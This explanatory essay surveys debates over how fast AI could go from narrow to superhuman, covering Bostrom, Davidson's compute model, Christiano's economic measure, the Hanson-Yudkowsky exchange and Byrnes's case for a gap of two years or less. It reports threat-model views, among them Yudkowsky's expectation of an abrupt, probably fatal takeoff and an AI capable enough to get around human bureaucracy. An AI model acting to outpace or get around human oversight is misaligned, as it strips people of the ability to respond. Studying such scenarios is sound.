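# Fast takeoff from narrow to superhuman AI: how long the gap lasts once a method starts to work

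## The claim and how to measure the gap

A takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability, or less, to superintelligence. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion" among machines that design better machines. Estimates of how long a takeoff would last range from minutes to centuries, partly because people disagree about how AI improves and partly because they are timing different intervals.

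The fast-takeoff claim is that a new AI method which works at small scale, on toy problems or in a single domain, may need only a few more years to beat people at nearly everything. Steven Byrnes, who expects a brain-like learning method to displace today's language models, puts that time at two years or less in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025).

In this debate, a paradigm is a basic approach to building AI. One example is hand-coded search, in which programmers write the rules a chess program uses to look ahead. Another is large neural networks that learn from text. A narrow AI, such as the chess program, performs well in one domain or a few. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that can figure things out much better and faster than the best humans in essentially all domains, even if it doesn't know the answers beforehand. Byrnes imagines asking an ASI about cryptocurrency when nothing in its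 training touched on the subject. It might have no answer at first, but after a day of reading and trying out the code, it would understand the field better than any expert.

The gap is the time between a paradigm's first clearly relevant results and superhuman performance. How long it lasts is a separate question from when it starts, so someone can think the decisive method is decades away and still expect the gap to be short once it arrives.

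### Four yardsticks

The obvious measure is calendar time. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how long a machine of human-level general intelligence would take to become radically superintelligent. Katja Grace's chapter summary, *Superintelligence 6* (2014), gives his three classes of takeoff: fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years), and slow (decades or centuries). The classes matter because the length of a takeoff affects what anyone could do in response while it was under way.

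Calendar time doesn't show how much work the gap took, so the gap can also be measured in person-years of research. Byrnes guesses that a new paradigm would need between 0 and 30 person-years to get from its first impressive results to superintelligence. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from 2025 in which the same stretch takes millions of person-years. The world changes radically over months in both scenarios, but the amount of labour differs by a factor of roughly a hundred thousand.

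A third option is to measure the gap in compute, the arithmetic operations that go into training a system. Tom Davidson did this in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, using effective compute, which adjusts the raw count for better algorithms. If newer software gets as much out of one operation as older software got out of ten, that operation counts as ten. He compared the effective compute needed to train AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, with the amount needed to train AI that can do all of them. His best guess was that the second takes 10,000 times as much, though he found anything from ten times to a hundred million times plausible.

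Dividing that distance by the growth rate of effective compute gives the duration of the gap. The effective compute in the largest training run is the product of software quality, operations per dollar and dollars spent, so their growth rates add. With human investment alone, Davidson put total growth at about half an order of magnitude a year, at which pace four orders of magnitude take eight years. Letting AI do part of the research cut his best-guess case to about five years. When he ran the model many times with varied assumptions, the median was roughly three years, with a tenth percentile of 0.8 and a ninetieth of 12.5.

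This measure applies only within one paradigm, because Davidson assumed that developers would reach human-level AI by improving and scaling up existing methods. A new learning algorithm with a different relation between compute and performance could make the 10,000-fold estimate irrelevant.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who argues that AI will improve gradually, proposed in 2018 to measure takeoff speed by world economic output. He defines takeoff as slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before the first one-year doubling begins, and as fast otherwise. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, applied the same four-to-one ratio to history. It found only two periods, both before 3000 BC, in which world output seems to have doubled without first completing a doubling over a span four times as long.

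Christiano later worked through the arithmetic in a reply to the post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*. Suppose AI can substitute perfectly for people, so that world output is human output plus AI output, and suppose AI output triples every year. Set human output at 100. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output starts the year equal to human output, going from 100 + 100 to 100 + 300. Over the preceding four years, AI output has grown from about 1 to 100, which raises the total from 101 to 200, and ordinary growth in human output makes that a full doubling. Tripling therefore narrowly counts as a slow takeoff. If AI output grew tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling would begin with AI output at only 12.5 (112.5 becomes 225), and economic statistics for the previous four years would look nearly normal.

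Christiano thought the real process would be slower than this sum suggests, because people and AI systems produce more together than apart and because building computers takes time. He still raised his probability of a fast takeoff, by his own measure, from 30% to between 40% and 50%, mostly for cases close to the boundary.

### What "fast" and "slow" leave out

Labels such as "fast" and "slow" mean little unless a duration comes with them. A gap of three years is moderate in Bostrom's scheme. In Christiano's it can easily be slow, provided that weaker systems spread widely enough to double world output first. In ordinary speech, going from a limited system to one that outperforms everybody at everything in three years is extremely fast.

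Some of the confusion comes from using "slow" to mean "smooth". A takeoff is smooth if it has no discontinuities, which are single advances that exceed the previous trend by many years' worth of progress. Raemon, a LessWrong writer, complained about the mix-up in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. Raemon weakly expects a smooth takeoff to take less calendar time than a sharp one, because AI contributes to AI development throughout, whereas in a sharp takeoff nobody seriously applies AI to that work until near the end. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, which discusses Davidson's model, Scott Alexander used the face of Mount Everest as an example of something continuous but still dangerously steep. A takeoff can also be sharp but slow, with one sudden jump followed by a long plateau well short of superintelligence.

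Christiano's measure also depends on diffusion, the spread of a working technology through firms and society. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this in a long written exchange. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects an abrupt and probably fatal takeoff, pointed out that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the delay is "bureaucratic time rather than technology time". A better vaccine designer would therefore hardly change world output. He expected growth to stay on trend until some AI became capable enough to get around the bureaucracy, when it would be too late for the statistics to serve as a warning. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* likewise treats world output as an overrated measure.

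Davidson tried to define capability separately from diffusion. In his model, AI can "readily" perform a task if firms would profit from adapting to the AI and could do so within a year of making it a priority, whether or not any firm has done so.

In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, and expected the full automation of labour in 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), uses these answers to separate technical capability from operational deployment and from the transformation of society. The survey is old by the standards of the field, and the 69 years between the dates are more informative than the dates themselves. Wording has some influence on such answers, but Sarma and colleagues put its effect at ten to fifteen years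 for a given definition, so it does not explain most of the difference.

The claim that the gap is short is about capability. The gap would close as soon as a superintelligent system existed, even if most offices had not yet heard of it.

### Effort and difficulty

Bostrom also offered a simple relation for thinking about speed:

rate of improvement in intelligence = effort applied ÷ difficulty of improving

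Bostrom uses "optimization power" for the effort that people or machines put into making the system smarter, and "recalcitrance" for the system's resistance to that effort. Grace notes that the relation is true by definition. Bostrom did not mean it as a measurement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* points out that he described his equations as "intended for illustration only" and treated intelligence as a single number only for simplicity.

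Bostrom's relation is still useful as bookkeeping because it allows two different routes to a short gap. Suppose getting from first results to superintelligence takes 30 person-years of work. Fifteen people could do it in two years without any change in effort. Now suppose it takes three million person-years. A field of 10,000 researchers would need three centuries, and finishing in two years would require effort to grow to the equivalent of 1.5 million researchers, presumably because AI systems do most of the work. Byrnes uses the relation to make this distinction, and he expects low difficulty after a change of paradigm. *AI 2027* forecasts high and steeply rising difficulty, with effort rising even more steeply.

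Bostrom thought the difficulty of further improvement could be low if only one last insight was missing, or if a new system could improve by reading the whole internet or running on more hardware. He expected effort to rise once human-level results attracted money, and to rise faster after what he called crossover, the point after which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, but did not rule out a slow one.

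Grace found the case weak. She argued that if hardware and text are easy sources of improvement, developers will use them up long before human level. Large language models have since fitted that expectation, absorbing much of the web while still far from human ability in many tasks. She also doubted that crossover would come soon. For example, if Google made its search engine 10% faster and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, they would save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement would arrive 1.0005 times as fast. That feedback loop is far too weak to notice. Grace also observed that effort on many projects increases all the time without any of them coming to rival the rest of the world in producing what they need. Her objection applies to growing effort but largely not to low difficulty in a new paradigm, since that route needs no crossover.

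### Where the clock starts

All these measures need a start point, and the choice of start point can change the answer more than any fact about the technology. For example, a method's ability might rise by exactly one unit a year. It is first demonstrated at 2 units, starts to be useful to professionals at 8, and passes the best humans at 10. The gap is eight years if the clock starts at the demonstration and two if it starts at professional usefulness, even though progress never speeds up.

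The final stretch's share of the gap also depends on whether the gap is measured in time or labour. Suppose twenty researchers work on the method for the six years from the demonstration until it reaches 8, and two thousand work on it for the last two years, once there is money to be made. The first six years take 120 person-years of labour and the last two take 4,000. The final stretch is then a quarter of the gap in calendar time but 97% of it in labour.

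Real forecasts have the same problem. Davidson called his 20% threshold "fairly arbitrary". He thought 5% was too low, because a single success such as automated driving might account for it, and 50% too high, because AI would already be transforming the world by then. His median estimate was three years from the 20% threshold to AI that can do every cognitive task. The step from there to superintelligence is closer to the interval Bostrom had in mind, and Davidson guessed it would take less than a year.

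Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, sees the start point vary in arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that matches people across the board. Those who expect AGI within a year or two, she observes, disproportionately have a mild version of it in mind. They start measuring earlier, so their takeoff looks longer. Cotra would rather measure the effects on physical technology. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and spacecraft would make in each calendar year if AI took over all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. On the fast view she describes, AI becomes unfathomably superhuman within months, and technologies that would have taken people centuries follow in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, AI must first automate the physical side of its own production,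 the chips and the factories, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years.

Starting the count late also makes a short gap easier to find. Byrnes starts counting when a paradigm is already doing something impressive and clearly relevant to general intelligence, and he thinks most of the work comes before that point. By his count, a two-year gap is compatible with decades of obscure research on the same method.

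## Human evolution and past jumps in economic growth

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a long series of blog posts whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts as a book. Yudkowsky cited the evolution of human intelligence as a precedent, while Hanson cited the few times the whole economy switched to a much faster rate of growth.

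### From apes to people

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split six or seven million years ago, after animal brains had been evolving for some 500 million years. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same layout, with a larger prefrontal cortex. Yet only humans have writing, reactors and spacecraft. Yudkowsky concludes that modest changes to a mind's design can have enormous effects on its abilities. In his debate post *Surprised by Brains*, he imagines two observers who have never seen an intelligent creature. One expects brains and language to start an era of deliberate design, which the other takes to mean that brains might be about 50% faster.

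*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses human evolution to argue that each gain in intelligence is not much harder than the last. If it were, evolution should have slowed down as brains improved, and Yudkowsky sees no slowdown. Evolution took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, a small-brained upright ape, to *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million to get from there to modern humans. Natural selection can't plan and only keeps random changes that help their bearers reproduce. Engineers can hold a whole design in their heads, so by this argument they should find the same gains easier, and an AI that worked on its own design should speed up as it went.

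In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Scott Alexander uses the proportions of evolutionary history to gauge the time between chimpanzee-level and human-level AI. The seven million years it took evolution to cover that gap are 1.4% of the time since the first animal brains. The same share of the history of AI since the 1950s would be about one year. Alexander calls the comparison forced, and nothing links the two timescales.

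Yudkowsky prefers a looser version. If engineers needed eighty years to build an AI with the mind of *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished if they needed another ninety to reach modern humans, because most of the machinery would already be there. He makes an exception for the case where engineers match *Homo erectus* on most tasks by quite different means, as chess programs match people at chess, because those means might not extend to what modern humans can do.

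### What brains and genes would have to show

Yudkowsky's reading holds only if extra hardware doesn't account for the whole difference, and the evidence on brain size mostly supports him on this point. An organ can grow quickly under strong selection, so if a bigger *Australopithecus* brain were enough to make a person, evolution would have produced one much sooner. The step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, with far less dramatic results. The evidence also counts against the idea that every step up in intelligence needs exponentially more computing power, since a fourfold increase was enough for humans.

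Further gains in intelligence must also have remained useful. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work on 19%. If further thinking were of little use, selection would favor saving the energy, and the brain would shrink. The brain grew over most of human evolution, so Yudkowsky infers that better designs made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. Economists know a similar effect in lighting, where cheaper light can lead people to spend more on it in total.

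Brains did stop growing, however. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, and Yudkowsky accepts that the returns may have levelled off in recent evolutionary history. The narrow birth canal could explain part of this, though some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survived giving birth to them. A levelling-off at the top of the range is awkward for a takeoff argument, which needs returns to hold up there and beyond.

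Genes matter because elapsed time is a poor measure of how much evolution changed the brain. Selection on brains might have been a thousand times as intense among early humans as among other apes, in which case a few million years could have produced a huge amount of change.

Population genetics sets some limits on how fast evolution could have improved the human brain. A mutation that gives its bearer a reproductive advantage s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and needs about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so, where N is the population size. A mutation with a 3% advantage therefore disappears about 94% of the time. When it does spread through a population of 500,000, it takes about 875 generations. If each improvement had to wait for the one before, the few hundred thousand generations since humans and chimpanzees split would leave room for a few hundred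 such steps. Selection can work on many independent mutations at once, but the parts of complex machinery depend on each other, which may be why human brains still look like enlarged chimpanzee brains.

Yudkowsky uses the same formulas to argue that returns can't have collapsed. If they had, human evolution would have stalled, because mutations with tiny advantages hardly ever spread. But the formulas describe reproductive success, which is only indirectly related to intelligence. If early humans competed to mate with whoever seemed cleverest, a slight mental advantage could have led to a large reproductive one. Yudkowsky concedes this possibility but thinks it requires a strained reading of the record.

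Genetic evidence could in principle settle more of this, but it would have to show a fairly modest number of changes affecting the brain, with later changes adding about as much ability as earlier ones. Yudkowsky discusses one genetic finding, a 2007 claim by the anthropologist John Hawks and colleagues that human genes have changed up to a hundred times faster since the start of farming. That was roughly 10,000 years ago, far too recent to explain how humans and chimpanzees diverged, and Yudkowsky suspects that much of the change concerns things like digesting milk and wheat.

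He also argues that if returns had been falling, other species should have nearly caught up. Many species are poisonous, for example, and none has become dominant by having the best poison. The Neanderthals weaken this argument because they were close competitors who died out, so the lack of rivals today may be partly due to extinction.

### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano argues that progress is generally gradual because someone can usually build a slightly worse version of a thing before anyone can build the thing itself. The jump from chimpanzees to humans looks like a counterexample. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) responds that there was hardly any selection for the ability to produce technology. A chimpanzee's success depends on finding food, mates and allies, so there was little selection for being good at science or at passing on knowledge. Simple changes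 that would have made chimpanzees much better at both could have been possible for millions of years without being selected.

In a passage Alexander quotes, Christiano writes that evolution "changes continuously on the narrow metric it is optimizing", but can change very fast on others. AI developers care directly about usefulness, so they should make simple improvements to it as soon as they can, and it should rise steadily. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products but forgot to set up a sales department. Its sales jump when someone eventually notices, but very few companies would take so long to notice.

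The fossil record is consistent with both accounts. Intermediate creatures existed for millions of years. *Homo erectus*, for instance, spread across most of the Old World and probably had language but no mathematics. Yudkowsky interprets this as steady returns to selection. The record would look much the same if selection had started to favour tool use and language at some point and progress had been smooth from then on.

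*Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls Christiano's reply the "changing selection pressures" argument and says it has had too little scrutiny. A commenter on the follow-up post, *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?*, thought that such changes obviously existed, because humans evolved. The commenter thought the important question was whether AI developers would overlook equally simple and powerful changes. Christiano's reply assumes that they mostly wouldn't. Byrnes, who treats the human cortex as proof that a better learning method exists, thinks they are overlooking one now.

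When Yudkowsky and Christiano returned to the subject in 2021, Yudkowsky answered that the abilities that make up general intelligence come together. Selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting neighbours produced brains that could later build nuclear plants, although no ancestor had needed one. He agreed that progress should look somewhat different when developers aim for generality, but not that AI must therefore pass through a stage where it has most of the breadth of human intelligence and a fraction of its impact.

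Alexander was persuaded that the chimpanzee comparison deserves little weight, and Christiano's reply removes most of the reason to expect a sudden jump in usefulness. The reply is less informative about calendar time, because steady progress on the right measure could still cover the distance from chimpanzee to human in a year or two.

### How much of the difference is culture

No individual could build a nuclear reactor from scratch, so comparing people with chimpanzees is partly comparing a species that accumulates knowledge with one that accumulates very little. Yudkowsky treats this as a problem of dividing credit, since any share of the human advantage that comes from writing or larger populations can't also come from better brains. If culture was a threshold that humans have already crossed, a still more intelligent mind might not get a comparable gain from it.

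The timing supports the objection. Hanson's essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* credits unusually large brains, and the innovations they embodied, with making the growth of the human population possible. Our ancestors numbered about ten thousand two million years ago and about four million by ten thousand years ago. Their population doubled about once every quarter of a million years, while their brains were already among the largest on land or growing towards their present size. Nearly everything that makes the contrast with chimpanzees so striking came later, with little further change in the brain.

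Yudkowsky replies that the two causes depend on each other. He thinks chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would still not understand linear algebra after a million years. He also doubts that people are far past the threshold. Human communication is slow and loses a lot of information, whereas AI systems could copy themselves and share whole skills. But he concedes that going from no accumulation of knowledge to a little might matter far more than going from a little to a lot.

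Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disputes a related argument that because evolution, a slow process, built a faster learner, the human brain, AI training might also build something that outpaces it. An animal's genes carry almost nothing of what it learned during its life, so for hundreds of millions of years nearly all learning died with the learner, until culture provided a way to pass it on. AI developers have always been able to copy a trained system and train its successors on the same text, so AI has no similar one-time gain to make from starting to preserve what was learned.

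Culture can also shorten the gap. People needed thousands of years to work out what a modern library contains, but an AI can start with that knowledge. A system that had been too limited to use it well might improve very fast once it could. Developers already train weak systems on this knowledge, though, so some of the benefit arrives early and gradually. The culture objection therefore refutes the claim that a better brain alone produced human power, but it doesn't show that a better AI would need centuries to turn its ability into results.

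### Hanson's growth eras

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to world output over two million years. He found long stretches of roughly constant growth, separated by rare shifts to a rate more than a hundred times faster. To let shifts be sharp or gradual, he combined an old and a new kind of economy as follows:

C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

Here x and y are the contributions of the two economies, each growing at its own constant rate. When a is 1, the contributions add up. A larger a makes the change sharper, and a value near zero makes it very gradual. In the best fit, a was 2.4 for the shift to farming and 0.094 for the shift to industry. Hanson attributes the difference to farmers and foragers competing for the same land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other.

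| Era | Doubling time in Hanson's fit | Speed-up over the era before | Length of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 150 times, compared with the growth of animal brains | not estimated |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times | a few millennia |
| Industry | 6.3 years, or about 15 as observed | about 140 times, or 60 as observed | a few centuries |

If the next speed-up resembled one of these, the fitted model would give a world economy that doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) gives a range of a week to a month. That range seems to assume the shorter doubling time of 6.3 years, since dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months. If the shift were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, relative to the growth rates involved, output would be doubling annually within three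 years of the first clear departure from normal, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that.

In his growth-era argument, Hanson expects a shift lasting a few years at most. Alexander's description of him as expecting an AI revolution over decades or centuries, like the earlier two, doesn't fit these figures. Hanson differs from Yudkowsky mainly in expecting the whole economy to take part, without any single project racing ahead of everyone else.

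The evidence is very thin. Hanson had 54 data points, only two of them from before 10,000 BC, and two shifts between economies, plus an earlier one if the growth of animal brains counts as an era. The economic historian Brad De Long estimated the early output figures from estimates of population. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, someone who had built a much more elaborate model of long-run growth wrote that "the data are so bad" that advanced mathematics might offer no more insight than verbal debate. Other researchers fit the same history with smoothly accelerating growth, which leaves no separate eras to extrapolate. Hanson's best curve of that kind had an average error of 10%, against 1.7% for his preferred model, and it reached infinity in 2004.

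Hanson tested his models by fitting them only to data from before 1900. A simpler model, the sum of four growth curves, predicted that output would rise 35-fold over the following century, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred model predicted 22-fold. It had the industrial economy overtaking the older one in 2020, with world output then doubling about every 12.5 years. In 2022, Alexander put the actual doubling time at about 25 years. The model also predicted the next shift too early. If the industrial era had lasted for as many doublings as foraging or farming, it would have ended in 1976 or 1996.

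A shift of this kind also differs somewhat from the gap between narrow and superhuman AI. Hanson expected the shift to come from software copies of human brains, and cheap copies of skilled workers would be enough to cause it even if no machine is ever smarter than a person. His eras are a precedent for how quickly an economy might change once machines can replace people, which could happen before or after superintelligence.

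### One insight or thousands

Hanson's deeper objection was that ability is mostly an accumulation of small pieces. He asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the results to itself until it can take over most industries. Douglas Engelbart came closest to trying this, with a team that built tools to help it build better tools. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He understood very early what computers would be good for and had a skilled team for years. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up without having become radically productive even at improving its own tools.

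Hanson doubted that seeing modern software in advance would have helped Engelbart much, because good tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Similarly, even a spectacular improvement to one part of a tractor or a personal computer usually does little for the whole. If intelligence is like this, many people would still have a long job ahead of them after a new AI method's first impressive result.

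Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools didn't change the brains of Engelbart's team. He thinks the evolution of brains was different because of how quickly the output of the process became an input to it. He applies the same argument to all of economic history. Farming, science and computers all brought large gains, but nobody could use those gains to get a larger or faster brain. Growth rates from that period may therefore be a poor guide to an AI that can. He also thinks the quality of a mind matters more than the number of minds, since no number of chimpanzees could do a human scientist's work. Thousands of small insights might still be necessary, but a better mind would find them sooner.

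Hanson distrusted this style of reasoning. He wrote that it is "way too easy" to invent new mechanisms, and wanted people to test them on familiar cases before applying them to unfamiliar ones. Yudkowsky objected that everyone picks a different historical comparison. Ray Kurzweil, for example, would extrapolate the growth of computing power and get a different answer. Yudkowsky also thought that by giving such a specific doubling time, Hanson was claiming far more knowledge than anyone could have.

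Hanson and Yudkowsky's disagreement is easier to analyze using a list Hanson made during the debate of factors that let one competitor get far ahead of the others. One factor is how easily information leaks. Early humans kept their lead because chimpanzees could not borrow their genes, whereas farming and industrial techniques spread to other people. Another is what Hanson calls lumpiness, the extent to which quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones. Leaks affect who is ahead when a new AI method starts to work, while lumpiness affects how much work is left. Yudkowsky's reply matters most if a lot of work is left, because a short gap then requires AI to do much of it.

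## Steven Byrnes's case for a gap of two years or less

Steven Byrnes trained as a physicist and now studies the brain to work out how to make brain-like AI safe. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that AI still lacks a fairly simple central method, and that a small group could use it to build superintelligence before most people had heard of it. He calls this scenario a "brain in a box in a basement". In Hanson's terms, he thinks intelligence is extremely lumpy.

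### The undiscovered method

Byrnes points to the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, as evidence that the method exists. The cortex consists of about a hundred million copies of one small unit, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Byrnes thinks it starts with roughly random connections and learns vision, language, movement and reasoning by a single method, with help from deeper parts of the brain. The method can't be hugely complicated, because the instructions for building a brain have to fit into the genome. It is also very general, since people have used the same brain design for everything from foraging to rocket science.

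Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do. Byrnes points out that programmers could turn a complete and correct theory into software that sees, talks and does science as people do. Existing simulations are toy models with no practical use, so he concludes that nobody has such a theory yet.

One commenter on the post thought AI researchers might already have the method without realising it. Real neurons can't run the standard form of the usual training procedure for neural networks, so researchers might not recognise the brain's version of a familiar method. Several rival designs also perform about as well as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The commenter took this to mean that all these designs share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Another commenter, who had modelled structures beneath the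 cortex, suspected that those structures were what language models lack. If so, the next advance could add to language models instead of replacing them.

Byrnes argues that a much better AI method could exist even though companies have spent billions of dollars on AI without finding one. He concedes that people rarely overlook a hugely profitable technology for years, but he gives examples of simple inventions that came late. These include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the 2025 "torpedo" baseball bat, which has more of its wood where players tend to hit the ball, and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He also cites Judea Pearl's framework for reasoning about cause and effect, which looks simple in hindsight, though researchers had been confused about the subject for decades. Another example is the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize.

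These examples make it plausible that an important method is still undiscovered, but they are much weaker evidence about what happens after its discovery. A wheeled suitcase works as soon as someone attaches the wheels, whereas a learning method might need years of further work.

### How a brain-like AI would learn

Language models get most of their ability from imitation. During training, a model learns to predict the next words in human text, and it then outputs its predictions. Byrnes thinks imitation gives models powerful abilities quickly but makes it hard for them to go far beyond what people already know.

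People learn from each other differently. If Alice doesn't understand what someone says, she usually notices and asks about it, rather than repeating the sentence in similar situations. Children can even create a grammatical language without having one to copy, as they did with Nicaraguan Sign Language, whereas a language model with no grammatical text in its training data would never produce any.

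Byrnes expects this difference to affect how AI takes on new kinds of work, and contrasts three views:

- Economists who see AI as a normal technology expect people to do a lot of research and development for every new use, such as an industrial design process.
- Researchers who expect language models to become AGI think AI systems will eventually do that development work themselves.
- Byrnes thinks nobody will have to do it. There are eight billion copies of basically one human brain design, and a copy that wants to do industrial design can just learn how.

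Byrnes makes the same argument about robots. A person given an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot gets much better at steering it within a few hours, without any genetic change.

A commenter replied that it makes little difference whether an AI learns a skill directly or designs a training programme for itself, as long as the result is quick and cheap. Byrnes answered that such programmes are often slow or expensive. For example, he expected that developers preparing a language model to run a restaurant would collect emails and files from many successful restaurants, or build a simulated restaurant for it to practise in. For some tasks, the data doesn't exist. If every field needs a project like this, AI could beat people in one field years before it beat them in nearly all fields. The gap would be much shorter for an AI that learns new work as people do.

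### Training on a gaming card

Byrnes expects the method to need very little computing power. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch and run it at human speed. He puts the training compute at a thousandth of that used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model in 2023. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so the new method would take about 2 × 10²².

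A single card would probably need many months for that, so Byrnes expects researchers to use at least ten H100s, a chip common in AI data centres, and to finish in a couple of weeks. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so ten at full speed would take 23 days, close to his estimate.

Byrnes's figure depends on his views about what the brain computes, and commenters challenged it. One put the computation in a human lifetime at roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, fifteen times Byrnes's figure, and estimated that this would cost about $200,000 in 2025. Another argued that arithmetic is the wrong measure because brains send signals over a vast number of long-range connections, and graphics cards are bad at moving data that way.

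But even if Byrnes's estimate were too low by a factor of a hundred, training would take only a tenth of GPT-4's compute. At the commenter's prices, that would cost about $1.3 million, which is too much for someone working in a basement, but thousands of companies could afford it. Low compute therefore mainly affects who could build the system. It also affects the length of the gap, because researchers can try more ideas when training runs are cheap and short.

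### Why it would look irrelevant until late

Byrnes counts helping with AI research and opening up a large new market among the results that clearly bear on AGI. He gives two reasons for thinking that most of the work comes before a method produces such results.

One reason is that a brain-like AI can't get a head start by copying human text. It has to build its own understanding, somewhat as AlphaZero learned board games from scratch by playing against itself. Every obstacle to superintelligence that Byrnes can think of would also stop the AI from using language or doing useful intellectual work. If so, researchers would have to overcome all those obstacles just to get an impressive result, and there would be little left to do afterwards.

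The other reason is competition from language models. Because they can do a lot, a new method will struggle to attract attention or money until it does things they can't. Byrnes compares its likely status to that of probabilistic programming, a branch of AI that most people ignore, though it has enthusiastic supporters and a few niche uses.

Competition from language models affects when people notice a new method more than it affects how fast the method improves. As these models get better, a new method has to do more to stand out, so the gap starts later and is shorter by Byrnes's count, even if the method takes just as long to develop.

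The gap could also start earlier than Byrnes expects. If a small system learned a language from no more speech than a child hears, it might have no commercial use, but many researchers would immediately recognize it as a path to AGI. Byrnes counts widespread belief of that kind as part of crossing his threshold, and several years of hard work could still remain.

### From human level to superintelligence

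Byrnes sees many ways to improve an AI once it learns as well as a person. Developers could give it more neurons, run it faster, and make it more curious and less interested in status. They could also make a million copies that share what they learn. He thinks a single training run might pass both his starting threshold and superintelligence within the same week.

Byrnes considers an objection suggested by Christiano's work on gradual takeoff. Developers could use extra speed, size or copies before AI reaches human level, to make up for weaknesses in the method. These advantages would then be partly used up by the time AI reached human level.

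Byrnes responds by asking what would make takeoff slow. If one ingredient is easy to add, a slow takeoff requires some other ingredient to be hard. That bottleneck would have to let the method do impressive things but keep it short of superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments, and Byrnes can't see what it would be. He considers the possibility of 10,000 small bottlenecks, which is close to Hanson's view of innovation, but rejects it because he believes the core of intelligence is fairly simple.

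He also thinks researchers who got stuck could get plenty of help from neuroscience. Neuroscientists have published something like 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, but most are of little use to AI developers until someone understands its overall design. After that, Byrnes expects finding and copying the brain's remaining tricks to become straightforward.

Byrnes's argument does not require recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky has traditionally put much weight on AI that is good at AI research. Byrnes thinks an AI would have that skill because of a general ability that works just as well in other fields, so the decisive step would already have happened. Self-improvement would only shorten the last part of an already short gap. He also doubts that caution would lengthen the gap much. A group with a large lead and excellent secrecy could slow down to run tests, but he expects that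 to add months at most.

### Ryan Greenblatt's objections

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, replied in the comments. He accepts that a new paradigm is possible, but expects people to build weaker versions of it first. He also doubts that a simple core means quick development. He says a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet they took many years of research to reach their current level.

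Another commenter supported this with an argument from evolution. Because natural selection can't plan ahead, the brain's learning method must consist of many innovations that were each useful when they appeared. Engineers who have found some of them should therefore have something that partly works. The commenter granted that one innovation might still provide most of the value.

A third commenter replied by comparing copying the brain to copying a steam engine. Engineers developed the modern steam engine step by step from cruder engines that worked, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. The same could happen to researchers who copy the brain. The commenter also suggested that rat brains might already contain all the fundamental ideas. Much of the evolution from rats to humans would then have gone into things like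 blood supply, and an engineer could get the same benefit by changing one number and buying more hardware.

Byrnes agrees that brain-like AI may work badly before it works well. His claim covers only the period after it starts to do impressive things that existing methods can't. The evolutionary argument doesn't contradict that claim, because an innovation that helps a rat find food might produce nothing that an AI company would notice.

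The commenter who raised evolution then put the objection in a stronger form. The brain's method might involve twenty difficult ideas, which the genome has ample room for. With only some of them, researchers might build an impressive AGI that is extremely expensive to run or has only the abilities of an unskilled worker. Finding the other ideas could still take a lot of work. This directly answers the rate-limiter challenge, and Byrnes's claim that the core is simple doesn't rule it out, because twenty ideas could still make a fairly simple design.

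#### Mixing the new method with language models

Greenblatt expects developers to combine an early version of the new method with language models or other forms of imitation learning. People learn from far less text than language models do, but he thinks a brain-like system would still perform better with more human data. The combination would be useful sooner than the new method alone, and progress would look more like a continuation of existing trends.

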